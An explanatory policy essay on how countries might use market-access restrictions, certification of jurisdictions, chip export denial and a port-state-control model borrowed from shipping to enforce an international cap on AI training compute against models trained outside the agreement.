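# Market-access restrictions on AI models trained outside an international agreement

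## What a restriction on models trained outside an agreement would have to do

A market-access restriction on an AI model bars its sale, deployment, hosting or import in a country unless the model meets stated conditions. Countries already apply such rules to fish, factory goods and foreign ships, and they might also use them to defend a limit on AI training. Suppose a group of countries agree to ban training models above a certain size on their territory, and a developer then trains a larger one in a country that has not joined. The members have no authority over that developer, but they do have authority over what their own residents buy, host, download and sell.

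No agreement of this kind exists yet. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in November 2026, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned no limit on training in his account of the meeting, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### Compute caps and the reason to train elsewhere

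The usual proposal is a compute cap, an agreed limit on the computation used to train a model. This computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP takes ten times as much arithmetic as training one with 10^25. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil built an early draft treaty around such a cap, and Wasil presented the draft in *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds a strict cap in four of them, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

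The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, published one of those drafts in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. A cap at 10^25 FLOP would therefore forbid new models above a level of training compute that the leading companies passed years ago.

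Computation appeals to treaty drafters because it needs hardware that is hard to make and hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Dutch firm, ASML, builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, fabricates almost all of those chips. A data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling plant stands out on satellite images, but much smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings.

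A cap on training binds only the countries that join the agreement, called parties. A developer in a non-party country may train above the cap and sell a better product to the same customers that developers under the cap serve. MIRI's governance team expects firms outside the agreement to undercut firms inside it, and the disadvantaged firms to lobby their governments against joining. Researchers could move abroad, or a company could quietly send its forbidden work there. The result would be a haven cluster, a large group of AI chips in a non-party country doing the training that the parties forbid.

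American export controls already face a similar problem. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips can rent time on them in other countries' data centres. The US Department of Commerce responded in November 2026 with a rule described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if the site gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. The rule also covers chips already installed if the data centre later starts to serve such a customer.

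That rule targets the cluster, and the United States can write it because the chips depend on American technology. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that data centres already serving such customers must get a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions. This is a strong threat to an operator that wants more American chips next year, but a weak one if the operator has all the chips it needs or can get them elsewhere. If the threat failed, the parties would be left with sanctions, sabotage or force against another country's territory. MIRI's draft allows targeted cyber and military action as a last resort.

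Acting on the model is milder, and a party can do it at home. If the developer trained the model to make money and the parties include the richest markets, barring it from those markets removes much of the reason to train it. MIRI proposes import bans on AI services from non-party countries partly for this reason. The American rule is slightly similar in that Commerce will consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, according to Asianet Newsable. The weakness is that a restriction only costs the developer revenue, so a project funded by a government, or one that can support itself on customers in non-party countries, would continue.

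### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

How well refusing market access works depends on how developers make and distribute models. Training a large language model begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts its numbers, called weights, so that it predicts the next piece of text better. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls weights the fundamental numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. They are stored in one or more files, which anyone with enough storage can copy.

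Fine-tuning is further training of a model's existing weights on a smaller dataset, for example to make the model better at programming or following instructions. It usually costs a small fraction of what pretraining cost.

In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to imitate them. No weights pass from teacher to student, so the developer only needs to be able to send the teacher questions and read its answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art model. The report also notes that distillation cannot directly push the frontier forward, because it needs an existing teacher. This limit does little to protect a compute cap, since the haven cluster would supply the teacher.

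Developers release models in two main ways. Some keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. A company can stop selling API access, but it can't withdraw weights it has already published. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, and users can tamper with them after release.

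### Four places where a party could act

When a developer sells access to a model from abroad, the weights stay in the non-party country, and only questions and answers cross the border. If the developer has a subsidiary, staff or a bank account in the party's territory, the party can give orders to the developer directly. Otherwise, the party has to work through residents who make the sale possible: the businesses that buy access, the payment companies that forward the money, the app stores that list the developer's app and, at the extreme, the network operators that carry the traffic. A bank or a hospital would probably comply, because its lawyers would insist. A private user who disguises his location and pays with a foreign card is much harder to stop.

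*Hosting on the party's own soil.* Hosting means running a model on one's own servers and offering access to it, whoever trained it. A ban would apply to cloud companies and data-centre operators, which are easy to find. The American chip rule suggests what duties they might bear. According to National Law Review, exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and their owners, and must treat a failure to answer as a warning sign. A hosting ban would have to require more, because an operator can know who rents its machines without knowing which model they run. Some users would also need no outside host. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that using a current system takes far less computation than building one, so many firms and states could run even the most advanced models once they had the weights.

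*Distribution of weights.* A party can order websites that host model files for download, the best known being Hugging Face, to remove a model or block visitors from its territory. It can also forbid residents to pass copies on. The effect of these measures depends mostly on timing. An order issued before a model is published may keep it scarce, but a month after publication the party would have to track down every copy. American law offers little to build on. The United States adopted an export control on the weights of the most advanced models in January 2025, as part of a wider rule that the government later said it would not enforce. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule removed the control. The control was also meant to stop controlled weights from leaving the country, whereas a party to a compute cap would want to stop foreign weights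 from entering.

*Products with the model inside.* A car's voice assistant may run on a forbidden model, and so may an accounting program or a toy. The party can order importers, manufacturers and shops not to sell such goods, and customs and product-safety authorities are used to this kind of work. But the importer often doesn't know which model is inside and must take the supplier's word for it. It is also unclear how far the ban should reach. Trager and colleagues propose that states refuse goods whose supply chains embody AI from countries without certification. Read broadly, that could cover a chair designed with a forbidden model's help, even though the chair contains no software.

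### Models H, F and D

Suppose, for all the cases that follow, that the parties have agreed on a cap of 10^25 FLOP. A developer in a non-party country trains model H with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the cap. A company in a party country obtains H's weights and fine-tunes them with a further 10^24 FLOP, 1 percent of the compute used to train H, to produce model F. Another company trains a student model, D, on H's outputs with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the cap.

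The full text of MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), rates one H100 at 989 trillion operations per second. One can use that figure to calculate how long each model would take to train on 1,000 H100s.

| Model | Its own training | Its own training plus H's | Time on 1,000 H100s at full rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | about 3.2 years |
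| F | 10^24 FLOP | 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP | about 12 days |
| D | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP | about 59 days |

Real training runs fall well short of the chips' rated speed. At 40 percent of that speed, a developer would need about 8,000 H100s to finish H within a year, and many more to finish sooner. A cluster of 8,000 is close to the size at which satellites find data centres reliably, so the parties would quite likely know that the haven cluster existed, though Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a determined state might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. F and D would be harder to detect. A site with 1,000 H100s draws about 1 megawatt and uses the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, so once H exists, its descendants can come from almost anywhere.

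Whether F and D break the cap depends on which computation counts toward it. If only the computation each developer added counts, both models are legal. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) lists fine-tuning and distillation among the techniques that raise a model's capability while letting its developer stay below a legal threshold. Under the rule in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a fine-tuned model's total includes the computation used to train the model it started from, and a distilled model's total includes the teacher's, which puts both F and D at more than ten times the cap. This stricter rule seems the only one that would protect a cap from this kind of evasion, but to apply it, an authority must know which earlier models every model on the market was derived from.

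### Three questions for every case

The country might refuse one model, everything from one company, or all AI from a non-party country. The last option is simple to apply because the authority only needs to know where the developer is based. But it also shuts out small models that respect the cap, and it may miss F, which comes from a domestic company.

A restriction would require a way to prove where a model came from. To single out H, a party has to show that its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the best evidence is in the developer's own records, in a country with no obligation to help the party. Governments cannot check training computation well even at home. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the regimes it reviewed has an independent technical way to confirm that a developer reported it accurately.

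One way around the problem would be to test the finished model. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). He did not say what the first limit should be. Davidmanheim (2026) objected the same day, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, that Anthropic's models cut words into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which makes each piece easier to predict, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Measuring per character would remove that distortion. An inspector would still need the probabilities that the model assigns to each piece of text, and a company that sells access from abroad can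 withhold them.

The restriction would also have to specify whether it covers derivatives. If the parties refuse H but admit F, a developer can turn a forbidden model into a legal one with 12 days of fine-tuning. If they refuse F as well, they need a way to recognise H's weights after someone has altered them, and a rule for how much alteration makes a new model. D is even harder to deal with because it contains none of H's weights, and the only link between the two may be text that D's developer has since deleted.

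## Proposals to certify countries and refuse AI from the rest

In 2023 Trager and colleagues proposed a way to refuse model H without proving how much computation went into it. Members of their scheme would judge the country where H's developer works and refuse that country's AI if its government doesn't supervise developers properly.

### How a country would earn its certificate

Participating states would set up an International AI Organization to write minimum standards for AI regulation and audit governments against them. It would certify jurisdictions, not individual firms or projects. To be certified, a country would have to put the standards into its own law and show that it can enforce them. Trager and colleagues take the enforcement requirement from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. FATF grades countries on 11 practical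 outcomes as well as on their statutes.

In the version that they sketch, a certified country issues three kinds of licence:

- A developer needs a licence for each model trained with more than, say, 10^24 FLOP, and must describe the data, the hardware and the training procedure to the regulator beforehand.
- A firm that trains models at this scale needs a licence of its own, which depends on its security and its past conduct.
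- The operator of a data centre with more than about 1,000 chips needs a licence too, and may not rent computing power to unlicensed firms or projects.

These proposals do not cap training compute. A country could license a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and keep its certificate. To enforce a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the members would have to write it into the standards, so that a government would fail the audit if it let its developers exceed the cap.

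International inspectors inside a leading AI company might learn how to build its models and take that knowledge home, so under this design each government inspects its own companies and is itself audited. Small countries without a regulator could ask the international body to monitor their firms. A certificate is therefore only as reliable as the regulator behind it. If a certified government quietly lets a favoured company exceed the cap, other countries will keep admitting that company's models until an auditor notices.

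### What members would refuse to buy and to sell

Members would admit only AI products whose supply chains lie wholly in certified jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues apply this rule to "any AI involved in product development" and to both sale and import. H would be excluded because its country has no certificate. F would also be excluded, even though a domestic company made it, because H is part of its supply chain. D would probably be excluded too, since a teacher model is involved in developing its student.

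The rule formally covers all three models, but the certificate makes only the first case easy. F and D come from certified countries, so someone would still have to find out that their developers used H. The licences would help with D, because its developer would have to describe its training data in advance. F was trained with exactly 10^24 FLOP, which doesn't exceed the suggested threshold, so its developer might never have to disclose that it used H.

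Trager and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with timber. A sustainably harvested plank looks like any other, so the Forest Stewardship Council certifies every firm that handles the wood on its way to market. They note that digital goods can be just as hard to tell apart, and that techniques exist for marking them. A mark helps a seller prove a clean origin, but F's developer would leave it off. The parties would then have to refuse every unmarked model, including many small and harmless ones.

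They also concede that software is harder to control than physical goods, and expect export controls will have to evolve. The United States has since tried such controls on models. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Fable and Mythos, to comply with a Commerce Department directive, and restored it on July 1 after the government lifted the restrictions. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, reports that the government then went back to letting each company choose its customers. The Financial Times later found that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu. A subsidiary could work equally well for a seller. H's developer might set one up in a certified country and sell H from there under another name.

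Members could also refuse to sell chips, models and other AI inputs to uncertified countries, so that a haven would lose suppliers as well as customers. Trager and colleagues would borrow the methods of the existing export-control groups for missile, nuclear and chemical technology. Members of those groups share information about sensitive sales and agree not to undercut one another, so that a buyer refused by one member can't simply buy from another.

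### Permission to refuse, or a duty

In the weak form of the agreement, members can choose whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. If a member refuses AI from an uncertified haven, its own businesses lose a better or cheaper product, while all members benefit from the haven having fewer customers. Every government would therefore prefer that the others refuse, which is the free-rider problem.

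In the strong form, a country must write the restrictions into its law to be certified. A member that begins to admit H loses its certificate, and the other members must then refuse its AI as well. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the free-rider problem "to some extent". Enforcement continues by default, and a government that wants to stop it must persuade the others to change the rules. They also cite a study which found that international treaties with enforcement provisions tied to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

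The argument works as long as the other members are worth more to a country than the haven is. Suppose four members, P, Q, R and S, make up the certified market for AI, and admitting the haven, H, would be worth as much to each of them as trade with 35 percent of that market.

| Member | Share of the market | Trade it keeps if all four stay | If S has left | If P has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40% | 60% | 50% | – |
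| Q | 30% | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| R | 20% | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| S | 10% | 90% | – | 50% |

While all four stay, each keeps trade worth at least 60 percent, and none of them gains by admitting H. If S left, the others would still stay. But if P leaves, perhaps after an election, Q keeps only 30 percent and does better to leave too. R would then keep 10 percent and S 20 percent, so they would also leave. The example understates the incentive to leave, because it doesn't count the access to P's market that a member would regain by following P out.

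Trager and colleagues worry that the exit of one key state might set off a cascade that reduces the strong agreement to the weak one, if it survived at all. The duty to enforce makes this cascade possible because it forces Q to choose between trading with P and staying in the agreement. Under the weak form, Q could go on trading with P and still refuse H.

Someone also has to revoke the certificate of a large member that breaks the rules. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology, since powerful states might otherwise stay out. The states whose certificates matter most would then sit on the body that oversees the audits. The strong form would probably get small and middle-sized countries to comply, but the largest would comply only as long as they wanted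 to.

Starting with a club of aligned countries would avoid some of these quarrels. A club is quicker to set up, and its members trust one another's judgement more. But Trager and colleagues think countries outside the club would have less respect for its standards. A club also has a smaller market to withhold.

### Aviation and finance as models

Hopes that certification could work are based largely on other industries, such as aviation and shipping, which have similar audit systems. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does its own assessments and can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if the country's oversight falls short of international standards. Because the FAA assesses governments rather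 than individual airlines, even a careful airline can be barred if its regulator is inadequate, which gives it good reason to press for a better one.

Countries that fall short also get help. After a 2016 audit of the Kyrgyz Republic, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials. A country that can repair its standing has less reason to give up on the system. An AI regime would probably need to offer similar help to governments that want to supervise developers but don't know how.

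In finance, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts countries with weak controls on money laundering on a "black" or "grey" list. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. They add that money laundering itself is hard to measure, so these figures are better evidence that governments changed their rules than that laundering fell. They also note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must account for a good part of that improvement.

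Both precedents rely on checkpoints that downloaded AI models can bypass. An airliner has to land at an airport, where officials can see which country it comes from, and nobody can copy it on the way. Money is more like software, but large sums usually pass through banks, which need licences to operate. H's developer is in a similar position if it sells access through a local office and a local bank account, but a resident can download H's weights without using either.

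### Denying chips to non-parties

Later proposals put more emphasis on restricting exports. *Keep the Future Human* would have members restrict the supply of high-end hardware to countries that haven't joined, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The most detailed proposal is MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence. Article I reserves supervised AI work, and the chips for it, for members: "Non-Parties are denied such access for the safety of the Parties".

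Each party would have 120 days to bring every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites, where inspectors could monitor how the owners use them. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onward, and no party could sell or transfer chips without authorisation. Supervising the declared sites is also meant to stop developers in non-party countries from renting the coalition's chips remotely.

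MIRI's governance team argues that many of the problems posed by countries outside the agreement would disappear if those countries had no chips. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so a country that can't replace them would gradually lose the ability to train large models, and even to run existing ones at a competitive price. The plan uses import bans on AI services as a supporting measure, one of several meant to discourage countries from staying outside. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses.

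Unlike an import ban, withholding chips can constrain a project that has no need for customers, but it takes time to work. A haven that already owns the 8,000 or so H100s needed to train H within a year can finish before it feels any shortage. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would match H after about two years, and the haven would need only a tenth of the chips. MIRI would ban the research behind this progress and forbid the parties' citizens to help with it anywhere, but a non-party's own researchers could continue.

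Article XV of the draft, as MIRI's team describes it, also addresses the fear of a cascade. A state that wants to leave must first spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and it remains subject to sanctions and sabotage if it then races for superintelligence. This would make leaving much less attractive than under Trager's scheme, but it is unclear whether the United States or China would dismantle its own data centres before leaving.

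By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit for new training. Many of these models are open-weight. The commentary on Article IV says it is "not feasible to prevent people from using them" and instead limits further training of such models to 10^23 FLOP.

Some descendants of H would also exceed that limit. The commentary explains the limit as a rule for models older than the agreement, but the draft defines post-training as any training after a model's initial pretraining, whatever the model's age. F's 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning is ten times the limit, and D's 5 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds the limit for new models. Neither result depends on where H came from, however, and a company could still fine-tune H with just under 10^22 FLOP, about a week on 16 H100s, without seeking approval under Article IV.

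So these rules restrict further training of H inside the coalition and leave its use to other measures. MIRI's team recognises the danger that a non-party could develop a model more capable than any available to members, and its draft aims to stop such a model from being built. The team writes that if a system that is dangerous merely to run did appear, governments would also have to control its use, which would take more invasive measures than the draft proposes.

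### A coalition without the superpowers

A post by eva_b on the forum LessWrong, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, summarises a plan that, unlike MIRI's, doesn't need the United States or China from the start. Middle powers can't win a race to superintelligence, and each alone is too weak to stop one, so they would form a coalition and steadily increase the disadvantages of staying outside it. The agreement would take effect once its signatories represent at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population.

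Members would limit the AI hardware and software they sell to outsiders, and refuse or restrict the AI services outsiders offer them. If an outsider continued forbidden research, members would impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. The agreement would set the penalty for each act in advance, and all members would respond together so that any retaliation would fall on the whole group. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

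The post's proposal is closer to a market-access restriction than MIRI's draft is, but it doesn't clearly cover open weights. A subscription to H is plainly an AI service from a non-member. It is less clear that a free file of weights is one, and the post mentions software only in connection with exports. The post has no rule for derivatives or for models trained before the coalition formed. It does recommend technical rules such as articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft, and a coalition that adopted those articles would thereby limit further training to 10^23 FLOP.

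A coalition that starts with 20 percent of the world economy would leave the other 80 percent open to H. eva_b expects the coalition to grow, because each new member makes membership more valuable and isolation more damaging, until the superpowers prefer to join. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy writer Anton Leicht attributes the underlying paper to the organisations Conjecture and ControlAI and calls it "an admirably honest account of what it would take". But he sees no way that the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy.

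The restrictions would also hurt the members themselves. In another essay, *import imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers need frontier AI and should secure it through import deals with several suppliers. A coalition that refused the best models from both superpowers would give up most of what he wants these countries to buy. The members' bargaining power might not last either. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that a country with a large market for AI services may be able to use that market as a threat only once, because suppliers will then look for customers elsewhere.

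### Developers who need no customers

All these import rules depend on the developer of H wanting to sell it. Suppose a company expects to spend $1 billion on H and to earn $1.2 billion from customers in party countries and $300 million from customers elsewhere. Without a restriction, it makes $500 million. If the parties shut H out completely, it loses $700 million, so a sensible company wouldn't train the model. But if 60 percent of the sales in party countries survive, through resellers, disguised locations or products with H hidden inside, revenue is $1.02 billion, just enough to cover the $1 billion. To make H unprofitable in this example, the restriction has to stop more than about 42 percent of sales in party countries.

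The developer may instead want H for its own use. The 8,000 chips needed to train H in a year would cost around $250 million at the price in MIRI's draft, which is about $500,000 for 16 H100s. Power, buildings and staff would add to that, but many governments could pay the whole bill without any subscription revenue. An army that wants H for planning or cyberattacks would lose nothing if other countries barred its sale, and a laboratory that wants H to help build an even more powerful model would lose only some income.

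A broad import rule gives the parties a little more leverage. A manufacturer that runs its factories with H may not care about selling H, but it does want to export its goods, and Trager and colleagues would let members refuse goods with uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chain. Enforcing this rule would be laborious, and it would still miss military and intelligence projects. Their scheme deliberately covers only civilian AI, and they expect arms control to take much longer. eva_b similarly concedes that once the superpowers believe superintelligence is within reach, "even comprehensive economic isolation may prove insufficient".

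The threat of refusal also has to reach commercial developers before they train H if it is to change their minds. Once a company has paid for training, it will sell H wherever the price covers the cost of running it. If the parties are the only customers worth having, the company may even publish the weights, since it would give up little revenue and might gain users, reputation or its government's gratitude. The parties would find that version of H the hardest to keep out. To deter the training run, they would have to announce the restriction early, and the developer would have to believe that they will still enforce it when offered a better model than any of their own.

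## Port state control of ships under flags of convenience

Trager and colleagues would judge a developer by its country. Port authorities have dealt with a similar problem for decades by inspecting individual ships. A ship that enters Rotterdam may belong to a Greek company and fly the flag of Panama, but Dutch inspectors can still check it against international safety rules and detain it if it fails. With a similar approach to AI, a party could refuse model H and still admit other models from the same country.

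### Why owners choose a distant flag

Every merchant ship needs to be registered in a country, called its flag state, which gives the ship its nationality and is responsible for enforcing most of the rules on board. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but doesn't define it, and many countries register ships whose owners have no other connection with the country. An owner who uses such a flag of convenience can often pay less tax, hire a cheaper crew from abroad and face less supervision. The registry earns fees from every ship, so a country that enforces the rules strictly may lose business to one that doesn't.

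A government might welcome a haven cluster for similar reasons, but moving there would be harder than changing flags. An owner can reflag a ship with paperwork while it continues on its usual route, whereas H's developer would need chips and electricity in the new country.

### Why a port may act

On the high seas, a ship is normally subject only to its flag state. But a port is part of a country's territory, so that country can set conditions for entry, and Article 25 of UNCLOS recognises its right to enforce them. Under Article 218, as summarised in IAPH's *United Nations Convention*, a guide for port operators, a state may also investigate whether a ship voluntarily in one of its ports discharged oil or other pollutants far outside the state's own waters.

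A party to a compute cap would want a similar power, since H's developer exceeded the cap in another country. But Article 218 covers only discharges that break international rules adopted through the competent organisation or a general diplomatic conference. A cap agreed by a few countries might not have the same standing with other countries.

Some shipping treaties also cover ships of countries that haven't joined them. Article 5(4) of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, requires parties to apply its rules to the ships of non-parties "as may be necessary to ensure that no more favourable treatment is given" (Centre for International Law, *1978 Protocol Relating to the 1973 International Convention*, 2019). RISK4SEA's *Ships of Non-Parties* cites the same rule in Article I(3) of the 1988 protocol to SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and in conventions on crew training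 and ballast water. *What is the "no more favourable treatment" clause* (Lo Piccolo, 2022), a help page of the Bahamas ship registry, explains that the rule protects ships of countries that have ratified a treaty from unfair competition by ships of countries that haven't.

MIRI's governance team has the same worry about AI companies outside an agreement. A similar clause in a compute-cap agreement would limit every model sold in a party's territory to 10^25 FLOP of training compute, wherever it was trained, so H would fail but a small model from the same country would pass. The clause might also reduce the risk of a cascade of exits like the one Trager and colleagues fear. If member P left, member Q could still buy any of P's models that met the cap, so Q would lose less by staying.

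### How inspectors choose and check a ship

In March 1978 the supertanker Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany and caused a massive oil spill. European maritime authorities were then about to start enforcing an agreement that mainly covered the living and working conditions of crews. According to IAPH's *Paris Memorandum of Understanding*, the public outcry over the spill led them to write a more comprehensive agreement, which they signed in Paris in January 1982. Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* lists 27 participating authorities, which cover most of coastal Europe and Canada. Russia's membership has been suspended since May 2022.

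The Memorandum is a voluntary agreement between agencies. The European Union later based a directive on it, as the Council of the EU recalls in the preamble to a recent amendment, so EU member states now have a legal duty to inspect ships. AI regulators could start the same way, by agreeing on common checks before their governments agree on a treaty.

Port state control begins before a ship arrives. According to the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's notice on *The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2025* (2025), a shared system rates every ship as high, standard or low risk and recalculates the rating daily. The rating depends on the ship's type, age and flag, the records of the company that manages it and the organisation that certified it, and the defects and detentions that inspectors recorded over the past 36 months.

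A high-risk ship is due for inspection 6 months after its last one, a standard-risk ship after 12 months and a low-risk ship after 36. Inspectors may inspect them earlier, from 5, 10 and 24 months respectively. Some warning signs make a ship due for inspection immediately. Harbour pilots, who board ships to guide them into port, must report anything that looks dangerous.

The inspector checks the ship's certificates, confirms that the crew has repaired any faults from the last visit, and looks over the bridge, the engine room, the crew's quarters and other areas. MARPOL allows the inspector only to check for a valid certificate unless there are "clear grounds" to believe that the ship's condition doesn't match it. If there are, the inspector examines the ship in more detail. High-risk ships get an expanded inspection anyway, as do tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships more than 12 years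 old, and they may not leave until the inspector has finished. A ship from a non-party country has no certificate under the treaty, so the inspector must judge whether its condition is equivalent to what the treaty requires.

If the inspector finds a defect that is clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, the authority detains the ship until the crew removes the hazard. The owner pays for the inspection and loses income every day the ship is idle. If the port can't carry out the repair, the authority may let the ship sail to the nearest suitable yard. The owner can appeal, but the ship remains detained during the appeal. MARPOL entitles the owner to compensation for undue delay, but the Memorandum requires the owner to prove that the delay was undue.

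The last step is refusal of access, usually called a ban. Paris MoU's *Refusal of Access (banning)* gives three grounds:

- The ship flies a flag on the Memorandum's grey list and inspectors have detained it three times in 24 months, or it flies a black-list flag and they have detained it three times in 36 months.
- It leaves port in breach of a detention order.
- It fails to call at the agreed repair yard.

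A first ban for repeated detentions lasts at least 3 months, a second at least 12 and a third at least 24. Another detention after that excludes the ship permanently. Selling the ship or changing its flag doesn't cancel a ban.

The *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (Centre for International Law, 2019) requires authorities to inspect ships "without discrimination as to flag". The same safety standards therefore apply to every ship, but its flag affects how often inspectors visit and how easily it can be banned.

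### White, grey and black flags

The Memorandum's secretariat sorts flags into three lists by counting inspections and detentions over three years. It treats a detention rate of 7 percent as the yardstick and allows for chance. If inspectors have visited a flag's ships N times, a flag with a true rate of 7 percent would expect 0.07N detentions. The limits are:

- black list: more than 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93) detentions
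- white list: fewer than 0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93) detentions

Flags between the limits go on the grey list. The square root measures how much the number of detentions would vary at random, and the factor 1.645 sets the limits so that a flag with a true detention rate of 7 percent has about a 5 percent chance of being placed on the black list.

Inspectors checked Panamanian ships 5,731 times between 2023 and 2025. The yardstick gives 401 expected detentions, and allowing about 32 either way for chance sets the limits at 369 and 433. Panama had 338 detentions, which is below the lower limit, so it is on the white list. The table applies the formula to the inspection figures in the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

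| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | White below | Black above | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | 104 | 140 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 369 | 433 | White |
| Tunisia | 31 | 5 | 16.1% | 0 | 5 | Grey |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 372 | 42 | 11.3% | 17 | 35 | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 4 | 15 | Black |

Tunisia has a higher detention rate than Saint Kitts and Nevis but a better listing, because its five detentions in 31 inspections could be due to chance. Flags with fewer than 30 inspections are not listed. The standard is also lenient enough that Panama is on the white list even though its detention rate is above the 2025 average of 4.18 percent.

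A place on the white list is valuable to a registry. Only ships whose flag is on the list and has passed an international audit can get the low-risk rating, which can spare them inspections for up to three years. Panama had been on the grey list for several years, and The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU "White List"* describes how its government purged the registry and improved its administration. Panama's detention rate seems to have improved over the same period. Inspectors detained Panamanian ships in 5.2 percent of inspections in 2024 and 5.4 percent in 2025, so the 2023 rate must have been above the three-year average of 5.9 percent.

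Some flags of convenience have good records. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, three of the largest open registries, accounted for 35 percent of inspections in 2025, and all three are on the white list. The current lists contain 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black. Paris MoU (2026) expects new rules for rating flags to take effect in July 2027, together with an amended EU directive.

### What the inspections have achieved

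In 2025 the authorities carried out 16,474 inspections of about 14,500 ships. They found defects in 60 percent of inspections, most often in fire safety, and detained ships 688 times. They banned 19 ships, up from 15 in 2024 and 11 in 2023, but that was only about one in every 760 ships inspected.

Ships under the ten black-list flags made up 5 percent of inspections and 20 percent of detentions. Some of this gap is circular, since those detentions helped put the flags on the list. But bad records also persist. The detention rate of Comoros-flagged ships was about 24 percent in both 2024 and 2025.

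It is harder to tell whether inspection makes shipping safer. The detention rate has risen from about 3 percent in 2019 to 4.18 percent, and the Paris MoU found no particular type of defect behind the increase. Ships may have got worse, or inspectors may have become better at choosing which ones to inspect. Ten of the 45 bans between 2023 and 2025 were a ship's second or third, so a ban doesn't always change how an owner runs a ship.

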